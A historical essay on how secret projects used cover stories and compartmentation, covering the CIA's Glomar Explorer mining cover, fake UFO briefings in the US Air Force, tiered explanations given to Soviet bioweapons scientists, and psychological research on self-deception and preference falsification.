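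Steve Kemp never received clearance. His colleagues thought this was because of his well-known dislike of President Nixon, though Milgrom cites no document that confirms it. Kemp was too useful to lose, so he stayed on the project without knowing its purpose. During sea trials in January 1974, he and Canby rewrote the instructions for opening the gates in the bottom of the ship. Canby knew by then that a submarine was supposed to come through them. Graham was dying of cancer, and Kemp made inspections for him while Graham and the others kept up the cover story. Kemp learned the truth in 1975 with everyone else. He felt duped, although the details that had puzzled him now made sense.

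These recollections come from people who had decades to polish them, and nobody has counted how many other engineers guessed the truth. But together they show how a complicated false story can survive close inspection. Canby and Kemp both noticed things that did not fit, but each assumed there was an explanation he had not heard, which was reasonable on a Hughes project.

### What the Soviets thought

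Nixon approved the mission on 7 June 1974, on condition that the recovery not begin until he returned from a summit in Moscow. The Explorer reached the site on 4 July, the day after he left the Soviet Union.

Two Soviet naval vessels watched the ship for almost 14 days. Its crew exchanged messages with one of them about the supposed mining, and the Soviets at one point wished the crew well. On 18 July the mission director ordered crates stacked on the helicopter deck to stop Soviet helicopters from landing. He also had staff prepare to destroy secret material if the Soviets tried to board.

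The crew began lifting on 1 August. Partway up, several of the claw's arms broke and about two-thirds of the wreck fell back to the sea floor. The crew brought up the rest, found the bodies of six Soviet sailors inside, and buried them at sea.

It isn't clear that the mining story kept the Soviets from interfering. According to Marine Technology News, the Soviet embassy in Washington received an anonymous letter in late 1970 saying that the CIA was looking for a submarine lost in March 1968. Radiolab's *What Lies Beneath* (2014) quotes a former Soviet naval captain who said officers also warned their superiors about the ship. Soviet intelligence dismissed the warning because it thought nobody could lift 2,000 tons from that depth. Marine Technology News says the Soviets concluded that the Americans were looking for oil, which would mean they didn't believe the mining story.

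The Soviets' behaviour suggests that they did not know the ship's purpose from the start, though Thaler thinks they almost certainly did. They let the Explorer work in 1974, but sent a tug to guard the site once the American press had exposed it. Kissinger told President Gerald Ford in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* of June 1975 that the tug had been there since 28 March, ten days after the main exposure.

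### Rivals and diplomats

Several other companies really wanted to mine the seabed, and they thought Hughes was a competitor. The Texas Observer (March 1974) listed him with Tenneco, Shell and Exxon among the investors who would not wait for an international treaty. It reported that Deepsea Ventures, a Tenneco subsidiary, had already spent $100 million on seabed mining.

Deepsea's managers followed the Explorer's movements that summer from their offices in Virginia. The journalists Cockburn and Ridgeway wrote in the *Honolulu Advertiser* that the managers feared Hughes had started mining before them. On 15 November 1974 the company filed a claim to a stretch of the Pacific floor 800 miles west of Mexico. A messenger took it to Kissinger's office the same day, with a request for diplomatic protection. Kissinger chaired the committee that oversaw Azorian, so he already knew that Hughes was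 not a competitor in mining. Deepsea had other good reasons to file a claim and might have done so without Hughes.

A seaman from a ship hired by Kennecott Copper, another mining firm, described something similar in a comment under Radiolab's article. A large vessel circled his ship for about a week, and the crew decided it belonged to Hughes and joked about it at shift changes. His memory is the only evidence for this, and he never learned who owned the vessel.

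The story also reached the United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, where governments were negotiating who could use the oceans and who owned the minerals beneath them. Poorer countries wanted a share of the nodules, which they considered a common inheritance of humanity. Radiolab says the prospect of a mining rush caused "huge consternation" among the delegates.

The cover story may have influenced the American government too. Hans Binnendijk worked on Law of the Sea policy for the White House budget office and then for the National Security Council in the mid-1970s. In an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST, 2016), he said that the American position had given too much weight to the nodules and too little to military rights of passage. He blamed this mainly on the Glomar Explorer and said that officials might have been "hoodwinked" by "the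 CIA's cover story".

Binnendijk was speaking twenty years later, and he hedged his claim with "may". The newspapers had exposed the ship by 1976, when he joined the National Security Council, so nobody there could still have thought that Hughes was about to get rich from it. The Department of the Interior also had its own reasons to fight for control of the minerals. More likely, several years of publicity had convinced people that nodules were valuable, and exposing one false mining ship did not disprove that. In 1998 another veteran of the negotiations said that seabed mining had turned out to be completely uneconomic and that nobody was doing it.

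Part of the cover story later came true. From 1978 to 1980, Global Marine used the Explorer for real mining tests in water up to 17,000 feet deep, and the CIA's *Project AZORIAN* says a group of companies paid for the voyages. Thaler credits the CIA with bringing the industry forward by decades because it paid for so much of the early development. This claim is hard to verify, since Deepsea Ventures and Kennecott were already spending their own money.

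Hollett and Deepsea's managers created the same problem for the CIA. The agency needed people to believe the mining story, and sincere believers made it more convincing than actors could have. But they also acted on their belief. Hollett looked for customers, and Deepsea tried to protect its position. The CIA could clear Hollett for the secret once he became a danger, but it could hardly brief every mining company and delegate.

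### How the mining story came apart

The exposure began with a burglary on 5 June 1974, before the ship had sailed, when thieves broke into the Los Angeles offices of Summa Corporation, a Hughes company, and took cash and four boxes of documents. Afterwards, staff could not find a memorandum describing the CIA project, and nobody was sure whether the thieves had it or someone had destroyed it earlier.

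Months later, a go-between told the Los Angeles police that he could return the stolen papers for $500,000. He did not mention the memorandum. To find out whether the secret was safe, the CIA told the FBI that the memorandum might be among the papers. The FBI told the police, and the police told the go-between, which spread the secret to people who had no reason to keep it.

Several reporters had already learned parts of the truth from other sources. Seymour Hersh of the *New York Times* heard about the operation in 1973, and in February 1974 William Colby, the CIA's director, asked him not to pursue it. That September, a crewman told Lloyd Shearer of *Parade* magazine about the submarine. Colby confirmed the basic facts to Shearer some months later and persuaded him to keep quiet too.

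The *Los Angeles Times* published first, reporting from talk among local police that Hughes had a contract with the CIA to raise a Soviet submarine, but it placed the wreck in the Atlantic. The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* and Bennett date the report to 7 February 1975, while Time's *Show and Tell?* gives 8 February. Both may be right. Colby told Ford late on the afternoon of the 7th that the paper was about to publish, so its first edition probably went on sale that evening with the next day's date.

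A CIA official called the editor and persuaded him to move the story from the front page to page 18 in later editions. Colby then asked *Time*, *Newsweek*, the *Washington Post*, the *Washington Star*, NBC and ABC to hold their own reports, and they all did. Byron Price had made a similar request of editors during the Second World War, but most of them did not know what he was protecting, whereas Colby often had to confirm the secret to ask for silence. By March the public still believed the mining story, but much of the national press knew it was false.

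Jack Anderson, a syndicated columnist, broke the agreement on 18 March. He said that Navy experts had told him the submarine held no real secrets and that the project wasted taxpayers' money. The CIA's account describes his broadcast as a television report, but Bennett says it was on the radio, as do Aid and colleagues. Hersh's detailed article appeared on the front page of the *New York Times* the next day. Milgrom mistakenly credits Anderson with the February report in the *Los Angeles Times*.

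### Neither confirm nor deny

On the day Hersh's article appeared, Ford met his advisers to decide what to say. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, wanted to admit the basic facts because a denial would be implausible. Colby disagreed. He reminded the others that Eisenhower had made the crisis of 1960 worse by admitting to the U-2 flights, and warned that official confirmation would pressure Moscow to respond. Ford took Colby's advice, and the administration neither confirmed nor denied the story.

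The Soviet government also stayed fairly quiet in public. A CIA report that April suggested the government did not want to admit that it had lost the submarine, failed to find it and then failed to see what the Americans were doing. In June, Ford cancelled a second attempt to recover the rest of the wreck because the Soviets were guarding the site.

The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records of Colby's attempts to suppress the story. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency could release its records, say that it had none, or admit to having them and claim an exemption. Walter Lloyd, who had managed the project's cover, added another answer, that the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. Unlike a cover story, this answer made no false claim that an opponent could disprove. A federal appeals court accepted the approach in 1981, and lawyers still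 call it the Glomar response.

It also leaves basic facts about Azorian unsettled. Colby wrote in the French edition of his memoirs that the ship had recovered only the front third of the submarine, without the missiles or codes. Russian experts concluded in 1993 that the Americans had recovered at least two nuclear torpedoes. Estimates of the project's cost range from $350 million to $800 million. The appeals court noted suspicions that the CIA had invented the partial failure to hide a complete success, and wondered whether the ship had served some third, still-secret purpose.

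### Saucers over Nevada

Secret aircraft had been prompting reports of unidentified flying objects (UFOs) since the 1950s. According to the CIA's official history of the U-2, airline pilots sometimes saw the setting sun reflected off the plane's silver wings, far higher than they thought aircraft could fly. Air Force investigators checked the sightings against U-2 flight logs but could not tell the witnesses what they had found. The CIA historian Gerald Haines later wrote that the Air Force blamed ice crystals and other natural causes instead. The official history attributes more than half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s and most of the 1960s to spy planes, a proportion that UFO researchers dispute.

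In the 1980s at least one Air Force officer encouraged belief in flying saucers, whereas in the earlier cases the public had come up with them and the Air Force had tried to explain them away. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that an Air Force colonel had gone to a bar near Area 51, the secret test site in Nevada, and given its owner photographs of what looked like flying saucers, which the owner put on the wall. In 2023 the retired colonel told Pentagon investigators that the pictures were fakes he had planted to protect work on stealth aircraft such as the F-117, an angular black fighter that radar could hardly detect.

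Unlike a cover story about weather research or mining, a UFO story can work even on people who don't believe it. It could protect the F-117 because people who thought flying saucers were nonsense would also dismiss a neighbour who described a strange black aircraft, while believers would look for aliens. But it also attracts enthusiasts with cameras to a place that the Air Force wants everyone to ignore.

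Believers could also be harmed. Around 1980 Paul Bennewitz, a businessman in Albuquerque, New Mexico, filmed lights and recorded radio signals near Kirtland Air Force Base, and told the Air Force he had found evidence of aliens. William Moore, a UFO writer, admitted at a conference in 1989 that he had informed on Bennewitz for Air Force investigators and had known they were feeding Bennewitz false information. Bennewitz became more and more frightened and eventually went into the hospital. Much of this account comes from Moore and Richard Doty, a former Air Force investigator, who both admitted taking part in the deception, so the details are uncertain.

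### Yankee Blue

The *Journal* also reported that Air Force officers had told an alien story to some of their own colleagues. For decades, the introductory briefings for certain new commanders of highly classified programmes included a sheet of paper with a picture of a flying saucer. The briefers described the saucer as an antigravity vehicle, said that a programme called Yankee Blue was trying to copy its technology, and told the commanders never to mention it again. Many of these officers never learned that the story was false, and some had not even told their wives about it.

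The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which investigates UFO reports, discovered the practice while looking into claims of a hidden alien programme. One former officer was visibly terrified when he described his briefing, because he had heard that he could be jailed or executed for repeating it. An official later told Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, that hundreds of people had received such briefings, signed non-disclosure agreements and believed what they were told.

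Nobody has established why the briefers did it. It may have been hazing, a test of whether newcomers could keep a secret, or a deliberate deception. A deliberate deception would be a cover story only if the saucer explained something the commanders might otherwise have noticed. If it was a test, the briefers could have told each officer the truth afterward, but apparently they often did not.

According to the *Journal*, the defense secretary's office ordered the practice to stop in the spring of 2023. In September 2025 the Pentagon said that it had no record of such an order. An official could have given the order orally, or the search could have missed the record, but without a written order that part of the report lacks what would have been its best public evidence. There is better evidence that the fake material existed. A Pentagon spokeswoman acknowledged in June 2025 that AARO had found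 evidence of false classified documents about extraterrestrials and had briefed members of Congress on it.

AARO had left this out of the first volume of its historical report, published in March 2024. The *Journal* wrote that the Air Force had asked for the omission, while the spokeswoman said the investigation was unfinished. She expected the findings to appear in another report later in 2025. The Pentagon had not published the promised second volume by the end of that year, so the public still had no official account of how many officers had seen the paper or who had written it.

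### How a fake briefing turns into testimony

The first volume of AARO's report found no evidence that the government had ever possessed alien technology. It attributed the claims largely to a small group of people who had repeated them to one another. One interviewee said that a former officer had touched an alien spacecraft. AARO found the officer, who denied it and said the closest thing he could remember was touching an F-117.

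That was an ordinary misunderstanding of a real secret. Yankee Blue could produce much more convincing testimony. A commander might receive the paper in 1985 from his superior, in a secure room, along with other secrets that are true. Compartmentation keeps him from asking colleagues about it, and he has already learned that important programmes exist without his knowledge. When he talks to an investigator decades later, he is a frightened senior officer with a real clearance who is accurately describing what happened to him, so a lie detector would not help.

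A second officer from another base might then tell the investigator almost the same story. The two officers have never met, but they agree because both read the same piece of paper, so the second account isn't the extra evidence it would normally be. The investigator can only discover this by tracing the story back to the people who gave the briefings, and secrecy rules protect those people too.

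In July 2023 David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told a congressional committee under oath that the government had a secret programme to recover and copy crashed alien craft. He said he had not seen any of the craft himself and was relying on interviews with more than 40 witnesses. No public evidence connects those witnesses with Yankee Blue. But the fake briefings mean that many senior people could honestly report such a programme even if there were no alien craft.

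The story is also difficult to correct. An officer who has spent thirty years expecting the government to deny the programme may not change his mind when it does. An order to stop the briefings, sent to serving officers in 2023, would not have reached a commander who retired in the 1990s.

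## The Soviet biological weapons programme and what its scientists were told, 1972 to 1992

The false briefings in the Soviet biological weapons programme had a clearer purpose than those about Yankee Blue. The Soviet managers needed tens of thousands of people to work on weapons that their government had promised not to have, and they gave those people different explanations depending on their clearance.

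President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty at first but signed it in April 1972. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told Congress that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971. The programme became illegal when the treaty took effect in 1975.

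The treaty still made a cover story possible. It allowed defensive work, and American and Soviet negotiators had removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for inspections. The buildings also revealed little about their purpose, because vaccine factories and weapons plants use much of the same equipment.

Soviet officials kept the biological weapons programme extremely secret, even within the government. They classified it more highly than the nuclear programme because the country could admit to having nuclear weapons but not biological ones, and they created a special "F clearance" for the few people who needed access. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in a two-volume study of Soviet military planning based on interviews with senior planners between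 1990 and 1993.

### Biopreparat

Much of the concealment depended on Biopreparat, a state organisation the government founded in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian pharmaceutical agency. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* puts the whole programme at 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 people. Just under 40 of the sites belonged to Biopreparat, and about 30,000 of its staff worked on weapons. Many sites also made real veterinary and pharmaceutical products for sale at home and abroad.

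Ken Alibek, an army doctor who joined the programme in 1975 and became Biopreparat's deputy head in 1988, later described one of these sites from the inside. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) says that the plant at Omutninsk in western Russia officially made pesticides and other farm chemicals, and that it did make pesticides. Its guards wore no uniforms, and children played in part of the compound. Young officers practised growing harmless microbes on the pesticide line before they moved on to weapons. The factory workers thought the officers were pampered graduates and did not know what the training was for.

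Omutninsk's pesticides explained the plant's large tanks, but unlike General Electric's monkey capsules, they were also useful products and a way to train staff.

Alibek carried two identity documents, one showing his military rank and the other describing him as a civilian employee. At Biopreparat's Moscow headquarters, everyone pretended that the secretaries did not know what the organisation did. When a KGB officer brought Alibek secret papers, the secretary had to leave the room.

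The CIA and the US Department of Defense thought Alibek had exaggerated how much the plants produced, though Smithson notes that later visits revealed an astonishing capacity. Alibek's account of how the programme recruited and briefed its staff is easier to accept because it broadly matches what other former scientists have described.

### Two edicts

Soviet biology was far behind the West by 1970. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist backed by Stalin, had rejected genetics and ruined the careers of many who studied it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist and one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, wanted to catch up. He probably persuaded the country's leaders to pay for the new biology by arguing that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make weapons.

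Ovchinnikov supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would support you if you offered ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the remark is authentic, but several former scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and saw them as a way to gain political power and distribute research money.

According to Zilinskas, Brezhnev's government issued two edicts. The first, a top-secret edict in 1971, gave military biotechnology a high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, although Smithson and Alibek date the founding decree to 1973. The second, in 1974, set up a programme to apply biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry.

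The 1974 edict was useful cover because it gave an innocent reason for setting up new institutes, importing laboratory equipment and recruiting the country's best biologists. However, there is no public evidence that officials wrote it for that purpose, and the programme's documents from the time remain classified. The Soviet Union also had good reasons to want better medicines and crops, and Zilinskas treats the civilian policy as a real one. The edict is therefore best described as a partial rationale. Although the CIA would not have gone into seabed mining without a submarine to recover, the Soviet government might well have invested in biotechnology without a weapons programme.

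Some of the scientists may have treated the weapons work as an excuse to study genetics. Alibek writes that biologists were so eager to work on genetics that they were willing to overlook what the research was for.

### Four levels of explanation

Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred of the programme's scientists, describes four levels of access. At each level, they signed papers promising secrecy.

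| Level | What scientists heard | What the explanation left out or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | They would do research, for example on how a microbe causes disease | That the research was for weapons |
| Second | The research would only help defend the country against an aggressive American weapons programme | The work was offensive, and the American programme had ended |
| Third | The work was offensive, with an overview of some projects | The other projects |
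| Fourth | Details of particular weapons and some of the links between them | The full extent of the programme |

Few people knew everything that went on even in their own institute. Newcomers at the first level found it strange that they could not discuss their work with scientists in neighbouring laboratories, and they noticed unusual security around nearby buildings. Many suspected weapons but were afraid to say so, whereas the Glomar engineers had attributed such oddities to Howard Hughes. One Soviet scientist vomited within minutes of being briefed into the second level.

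The second-level explanation was a cover story presented as a secret, like the one told to Discoverer's uncleared engineers. A person who has just signed a secrecy agreement has some reason to believe what they are told next. Calling the work defensive also made it seem to comply with the treaty, since defensive research was legal.

In April 1975 a recruiter came to Alibek's medical institute in Siberia and offered him secret work that had "something to do with biological defense". Alibek assumed this was not the whole truth, as Soviet citizens learned to do, but he was 25 and too flattered to care.

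That summer at Omutninsk, KGB officers gave the recruits forms describing the research as defensive, then met each of them alone. Alibek's officer told him that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty against biological weapons, but added, "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek said he believed so too, and he writes that he meant it. The conversation took five minutes, and no official raised the ethics of the work with him again.

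But believing this did not settle Alibek's doubts. Another young doctor in the group became depressed and asked how physicians could do such work. After about four months Alibek had his father, a wounded war veteran, ask the defence minister to approve his son's transfer. The minister replied that the country could not spare Alibek, who felt trapped at first and then rather proud. He also enjoyed laboratory work and was soon promoted. Nobody in his group left the programme.

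Smithson writes that many scientists objected to the work but thought they would suffer extreme consequences if they quit. The scientists lived in closed towns, were watched by the KGB, and had no free press or independent parliament to complain to. They were also well paid and had access to special shops. Because they had these other reasons to stay, their continued work is weak evidence that they believed what they had been told.

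### A rival that had stopped

The programme was justified to its scientists mainly by claims about the United States. Zilinskas reports that he and Leitenberg asked former scientists about these claims for their history of the programme. All of them had been required to attend KGB briefings, where they were told that the Americans were developing offensive biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism.

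Zilinskas suggests that military scientists and planners might have believed them, but this is partly a guess. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of their 2012 book, the two historians interviewed only about a dozen of the programme's scientists. Their evidence on such matters came mainly from Biopreparat, and the military officers who ran the programme have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or was offensive.

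The claim was at least plausible, because the United States had run an offensive programme until 1969 and had earlier kept the Manhattan Project secret. Alibek and his colleagues thought of Biopreparat as their own Manhattan Project.

The claim was also hard to disprove. The Soviets said that Nixon had closed the government's weapons laboratories but moved their work to universities and private companies, and inspecting a closed laboratory could not rule this out. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer research centre, and he complained that the visit was superficial.

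Soviet officials may also have misread American publications. In 1970 a US Army journal printed a speculative article about a new kind of biological weapon. In the Soviet Union, such an article would usually have meant that the government approved of the idea, so Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably took it as a sign of American plans.

Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence had seen enough raw reports to know that the American programme had ended, but did not necessarily tell the people below them. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for new weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side of the Soviet biological programme, had to overcome opposition from colleagues who thought it useless, and he probably did so by warning of secret American work.

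If that is right, the same false claim helped persuade commanders to fund the programme and scientists to work on it. A general who had heard it from Smirnov could have repeated it sincerely.

### Help from Washington

American intelligence had made the claim more believable. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969, according to Leitenberg, they also used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The CIA and the National Security Council did not learn of this until early 1971. The deception stopped by the middle of that year, before any country signed the treaty.

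Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas later called the operation "a horrendous mistake". According to FAS's summary, they said it may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that they thought it might also have led the Soviets to greatly expand their work on anthrax.

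By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The two conclusions are compatible, because Soviet leaders could have chosen an illegal programme for their own reasons and then enlarged part of it because of false reports. The Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained never mention the American messages, but the earliest dates from 1986, about fifteen years after the messages stopped, so the omission is weak evidence.

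Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American programme could have been operating. That should have counted against the claim, but anyone who believed the work was scattered among universities and companies would not have expected to find such a site.

### Bad meat in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. About ten days later, a district epidemiologist told local doctors that the victims had eaten contaminated meat.

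Although people can catch anthrax from meat, many of these patients had symptoms of breathing it in. One physician compared cases with other doctors and realised that the meat explanation did not fit. By March 1980 American military intelligence had accounts from this physician and three other Soviet sources.

Compartmentation also hid the accident from people who could have learned from it. According to Alibek and Handelman, managers at other sites received urgent orders to improve safety, with no explanation of what had happened. Biopreparat did the same after a scientist died in a laboratory accident in 1988, although news of his death spread quickly.

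### Diplomats who signed anyway

Soviet diplomats had to deny the programme to foreign governments, though nobody had officially told them it existed. From 1988, Alibek was one of the supposed biological defence experts who helped write their answers. Many of the diplomats guessed the truth. One diplomat told Alibek and a general that he was not stupid and that they could at least be honest with him, but they kept lying to him.

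In early 1990 Alibek took a formal denial of the weapons programme to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov said he knew that "none of what's written here is true", but signed it anyway.

Biopreparat was also preparing for foreign inspectors. The government gave a special team the equivalent of $400,000 to make its sites look civilian. The team drew blueprints for an imaginary biodefence plant and hired civilians to pose as the plant's engineers. The blueprints were meant to suggest that the sites' strict safety measures were part of a national policy. By 1988 Biopreparat had a manual of likely questions, with answers for workers to memorise. The head of the institute doing this work warned in a report that only a very gullible visitor would accept some of the explanations, but Alibek rejected it.

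### Pasechnik, the inspectors and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, went to Paris in October 1989 to look at laboratory equipment and from there defected to Britain, where British and American officials questioned him. (Zilinskas dates his defection to March, but Leitenberg and Alibek both say October.)

Alibek says that no scientist or technician had defected from Biopreparat before Pasechnik. To protect the cover story, Biopreparat's managers decided to destroy all trace of weapons work at his institute and make it a truly civilian laboratory.

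Britain and the United States protested in private, in March 1990 according to Leitenberg and at the end of 1989 according to Alibek. In its reply, most of which Biopreparat wrote, the Soviet government said that the country fully complied with the treaty. It admitted that some research might look suspicious but gave the second-level explanation, that all of it was defensive. It also offered an exchange of visits.

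The two Western governments kept Pasechnik's information secret. A former American official later told Alibek that the governments had feared damaging other arms talks and weakening the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Alibek thinks this secrecy let the programme continue for two more years.

Between May 1990 and July 1991, Western leaders and officials raised the programme with the Soviets as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Leitenberg says Politburo papers prove that he knew about it.

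American and British teams inspected some of Biopreparat's institutes in January 1991. Their hosts planned the visits to leave as little time as possible for inspection and prepared cover stories for the most sensitive installations. But the inspectors were specialists who already knew from Pasechnik what Biopreparat was for.

The Soviet Union collapsed that December. Alibek resigned from Biopreparat in 1992, fled to the United States with his family and described the programme in detail to American officials. That same year, under pressure from Washington, the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. Leitenberg says the programme had continued until March 1992.

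### The defensive story returns

Yeltsin promised to end the programme and dismiss the officers who had run it, but the officers kept their posts. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British officials visit its military laboratories. Talks on arranging the visits continued until 1996 and failed. Three Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

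According to *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021), from CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre, senior officers who had been responsible for the Russian programme began to revive old Soviet disinformation in 1998. Since 1949, the Soviet Union had falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons. CISSM also describes false Russian allegations about a group of foreign-supported laboratories, most of which had been part of the Soviet weapons programme until an American aid programme helped to turn them into public-health laboratories.

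After Vladimir Putin became president, high-level officials again said that the Soviet programme had been strictly defensive. The official history was now the story that scientists had once been told in secret at the second level, that the Soviet Union was defending itself against an American threat. By 2012 it was also a crime in Russia to reveal information about the offensive work.

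## Whether insiders must believe the story: theories and evidence, 1976 to 2026

The Soviet scientists had so many other reasons to stay that the KGB briefings may have made no difference. The same doubt applies to any concealed project. Its leaders are careful about what they tell their staff, but the staff may not have to believe it.

One line of research suggests that insiders should believe the cover story, because people who know they are lying tend to do it badly. The opposing argument is that staff only need to keep quiet, which they can do even if they privately think the story is nonsense.

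### Deceiving yourself to deceive others

The case for belief began in 1976, when the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued in the foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* that if animals often deceive one another, natural selection will favour those that can spot deception. It should then also favour some self-deception, "rendering some facts and motives unconscious", because an animal that doesn't know it is lying cannot give itself away. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes the passage in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011) and suggests that no sentence in the social sciences may have packed more profundity into so few words.

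Trivers later developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel. Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* lists three signs that Trivers thinks betray a liar to strangers. Liars are nervous about getting caught. They try to control their nervousness, which can make them seem rehearsed. They also have to think harder than honest people, because they must suppress the truth while inventing a plausible story and telling it convincingly.

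People who believe their own false statements avoid all three problems. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) added that such people may face less retribution if others discover the falsehood. Von Hippel and Trivers argued that one person can be both the deceiver and the deceived because parts of the mind work separately, so conscious memories and attitudes can differ from unconscious ones.

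A concealed project can get the same benefits without self-deception by using an uncleared spokesperson, like the press officer at the invented weather centre. If the truth comes out, the officer can honestly claim to have been deceived too.

### The objections

In one of the commentaries the journal printed with the 2011 paper, Pinker accepted the paper's central argument but thought psychologists applied it too freely. He did not count being wrong or too optimistic as self-deception. Self-deception requires the mind to hold both an accurate and an inaccurate version of the facts, and the part with the accurate version must control what the other part learns. This is hard to demonstrate in one person, but it is a fair description of compartmentation, where people who know the facts control what others learn.

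Pinker also argued that a false belief is useful only if there is someone else to fool. Suppose you check the thermometer every morning and always dress too warmly. You could adjust the thermometer to read five degrees too high, or you could change your rule about when to wear a sweater. Adjusting the thermometer fixes the sweater problem, but it also distorts every other decision that relies on the reading. One night it reads 35°F when the temperature is 30°F, and the potted plants you left outside die. Concealed projects have the same problem when insiders sincerely believe the cover story, as the CIA found when a Glomar engineer went looking for mining customers.

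Another commentary, *Understanding self-deception demands a co-evolutionary framework* (2011), pointed out that audiences should have evolved too. If self-deceivers gain by sounding sincere, listeners gain by resisting them, and sincerity becomes less persuasive. A reporter who understands compartmentation has a similar reason to discount what an honest press officer says.

McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, objected that the theory ignores the moral cost that people feel when they deceive, and does not settle whether self-deceivers sound credible. They prefer an explanation based on self-signalling, which means acting to reassure yourself about what kind of person you are. This would account for the ritual quality of some self-deceptive statements. If they are right, staff who keep repeating that their secret work is purely defensive may be trying to comfort themselves,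 and the repetition would not prove that they believe it.

### Interviews in Munich

Direct tests of the theory came late. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports that Trivers, a theorist, did not test it until he met von Hippel. Few psychologists knew the theory, and most thought self-esteem or motivation was enough to explain why people overrate themselves.

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this idea by giving people a reason to persuade others. In Munich, 288 participants, each assigned to an anonymous group of four, took a ten-minute intelligence test of visual puzzles. The researchers then told half the participants that they could earn €15 later by convincing interviewers that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half did not yet know about the interviews.

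Before anyone met an interviewer, all the participants privately estimated their chance of being in the top two. The researchers set up the rewards so that an honest estimate gave participants the best odds of winning €3.

Half the participants were in the top two, so accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. Those who knew nothing of the interviews averaged 57.8%, and those preparing to persuade someone averaged 62.0%. This 4.2-point difference was barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if one person, who had estimated 5%, is removed from the uninformed group. A second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%. The combined evidence from all 688 participants is much stronger, but the effect is still modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations.

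The next stage tested whether confidence helped contestants. A computer showed each contestant a coloured ball, which had a 75% chance of being black for those in the top two and a 25% chance for the rest. The colour was an informative but unreliable clue to their rank, so by luck some contestants became more confident than others who had done equally well. The uninformed participants became the interviewers and could win €10 for accurate judgments. Each contestant stated their chance of being in the top two as a percentage, in a single sentence, and the interviewer had a few seconds to study their face.

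Each extra percentage point of a contestant's private confidence raised the interviewer's estimate by about 0.32 points. The effect was still 0.29 points after the researchers controlled for the number the contestant had said aloud, so the interviewers were apparently responding to something besides the words.

In a third of the sessions, the interviewers first read a three-minute guide to detecting lies, and confident contestants then gained no clear advantage. That would fit the objection about wary audiences, but the balls in those sessions happened to match the contestants' real performance nearly every time, so the researchers could hardly separate confidence from ability.

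The experiment supports Trivers, but the practical gain is small. If the prospect of an interview adds 4.2 points of confidence, and each of those points raises the interviewer's rating by 0.32 points, self-deception improves the rating by about 1.3 points out of 100. People can also easily believe that they did slightly better on a test than they did, whereas an engineer who has installed a spy camera can't come to believe that it is a mouse. Self-deception seems more likely to affect vague judgments, such as whether a rival is ahead or whether the secrecy is necessary, and an inside rationale usually depends on judgments of this kind.

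### Silence without belief

From the late 1980s, including in the 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for expressing, under social pressure, a preference you don't hold. The theory was mainly about politics, and one of its uses was to explain why the communist governments of eastern Europe looked secure for decades and then collapsed within months in 1989.

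In Kuran's account, people weigh the discomfort of pretending against the penalty for speaking out, which shrinks as more people speak. Suppose ten engineers at the weather centre all think the secrecy is wrong. Two would object if one colleague did so first. A third would need two colleagues to go first, a fourth would need three, and so on. At first nobody speaks, so a visitor would conclude that all ten were content. Then one of the first two has a bad week and complains anyway. The second joins in, which is enough for the third, and soon all ten are complaining.

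Compartmentation makes such a chain less likely to start. Staff who are forbidden to discuss their work with a neighbouring laboratory can't find out that people there share their doubts, and they may mistake the silence for agreement. Many new scientists in the Soviet programme were in this position.

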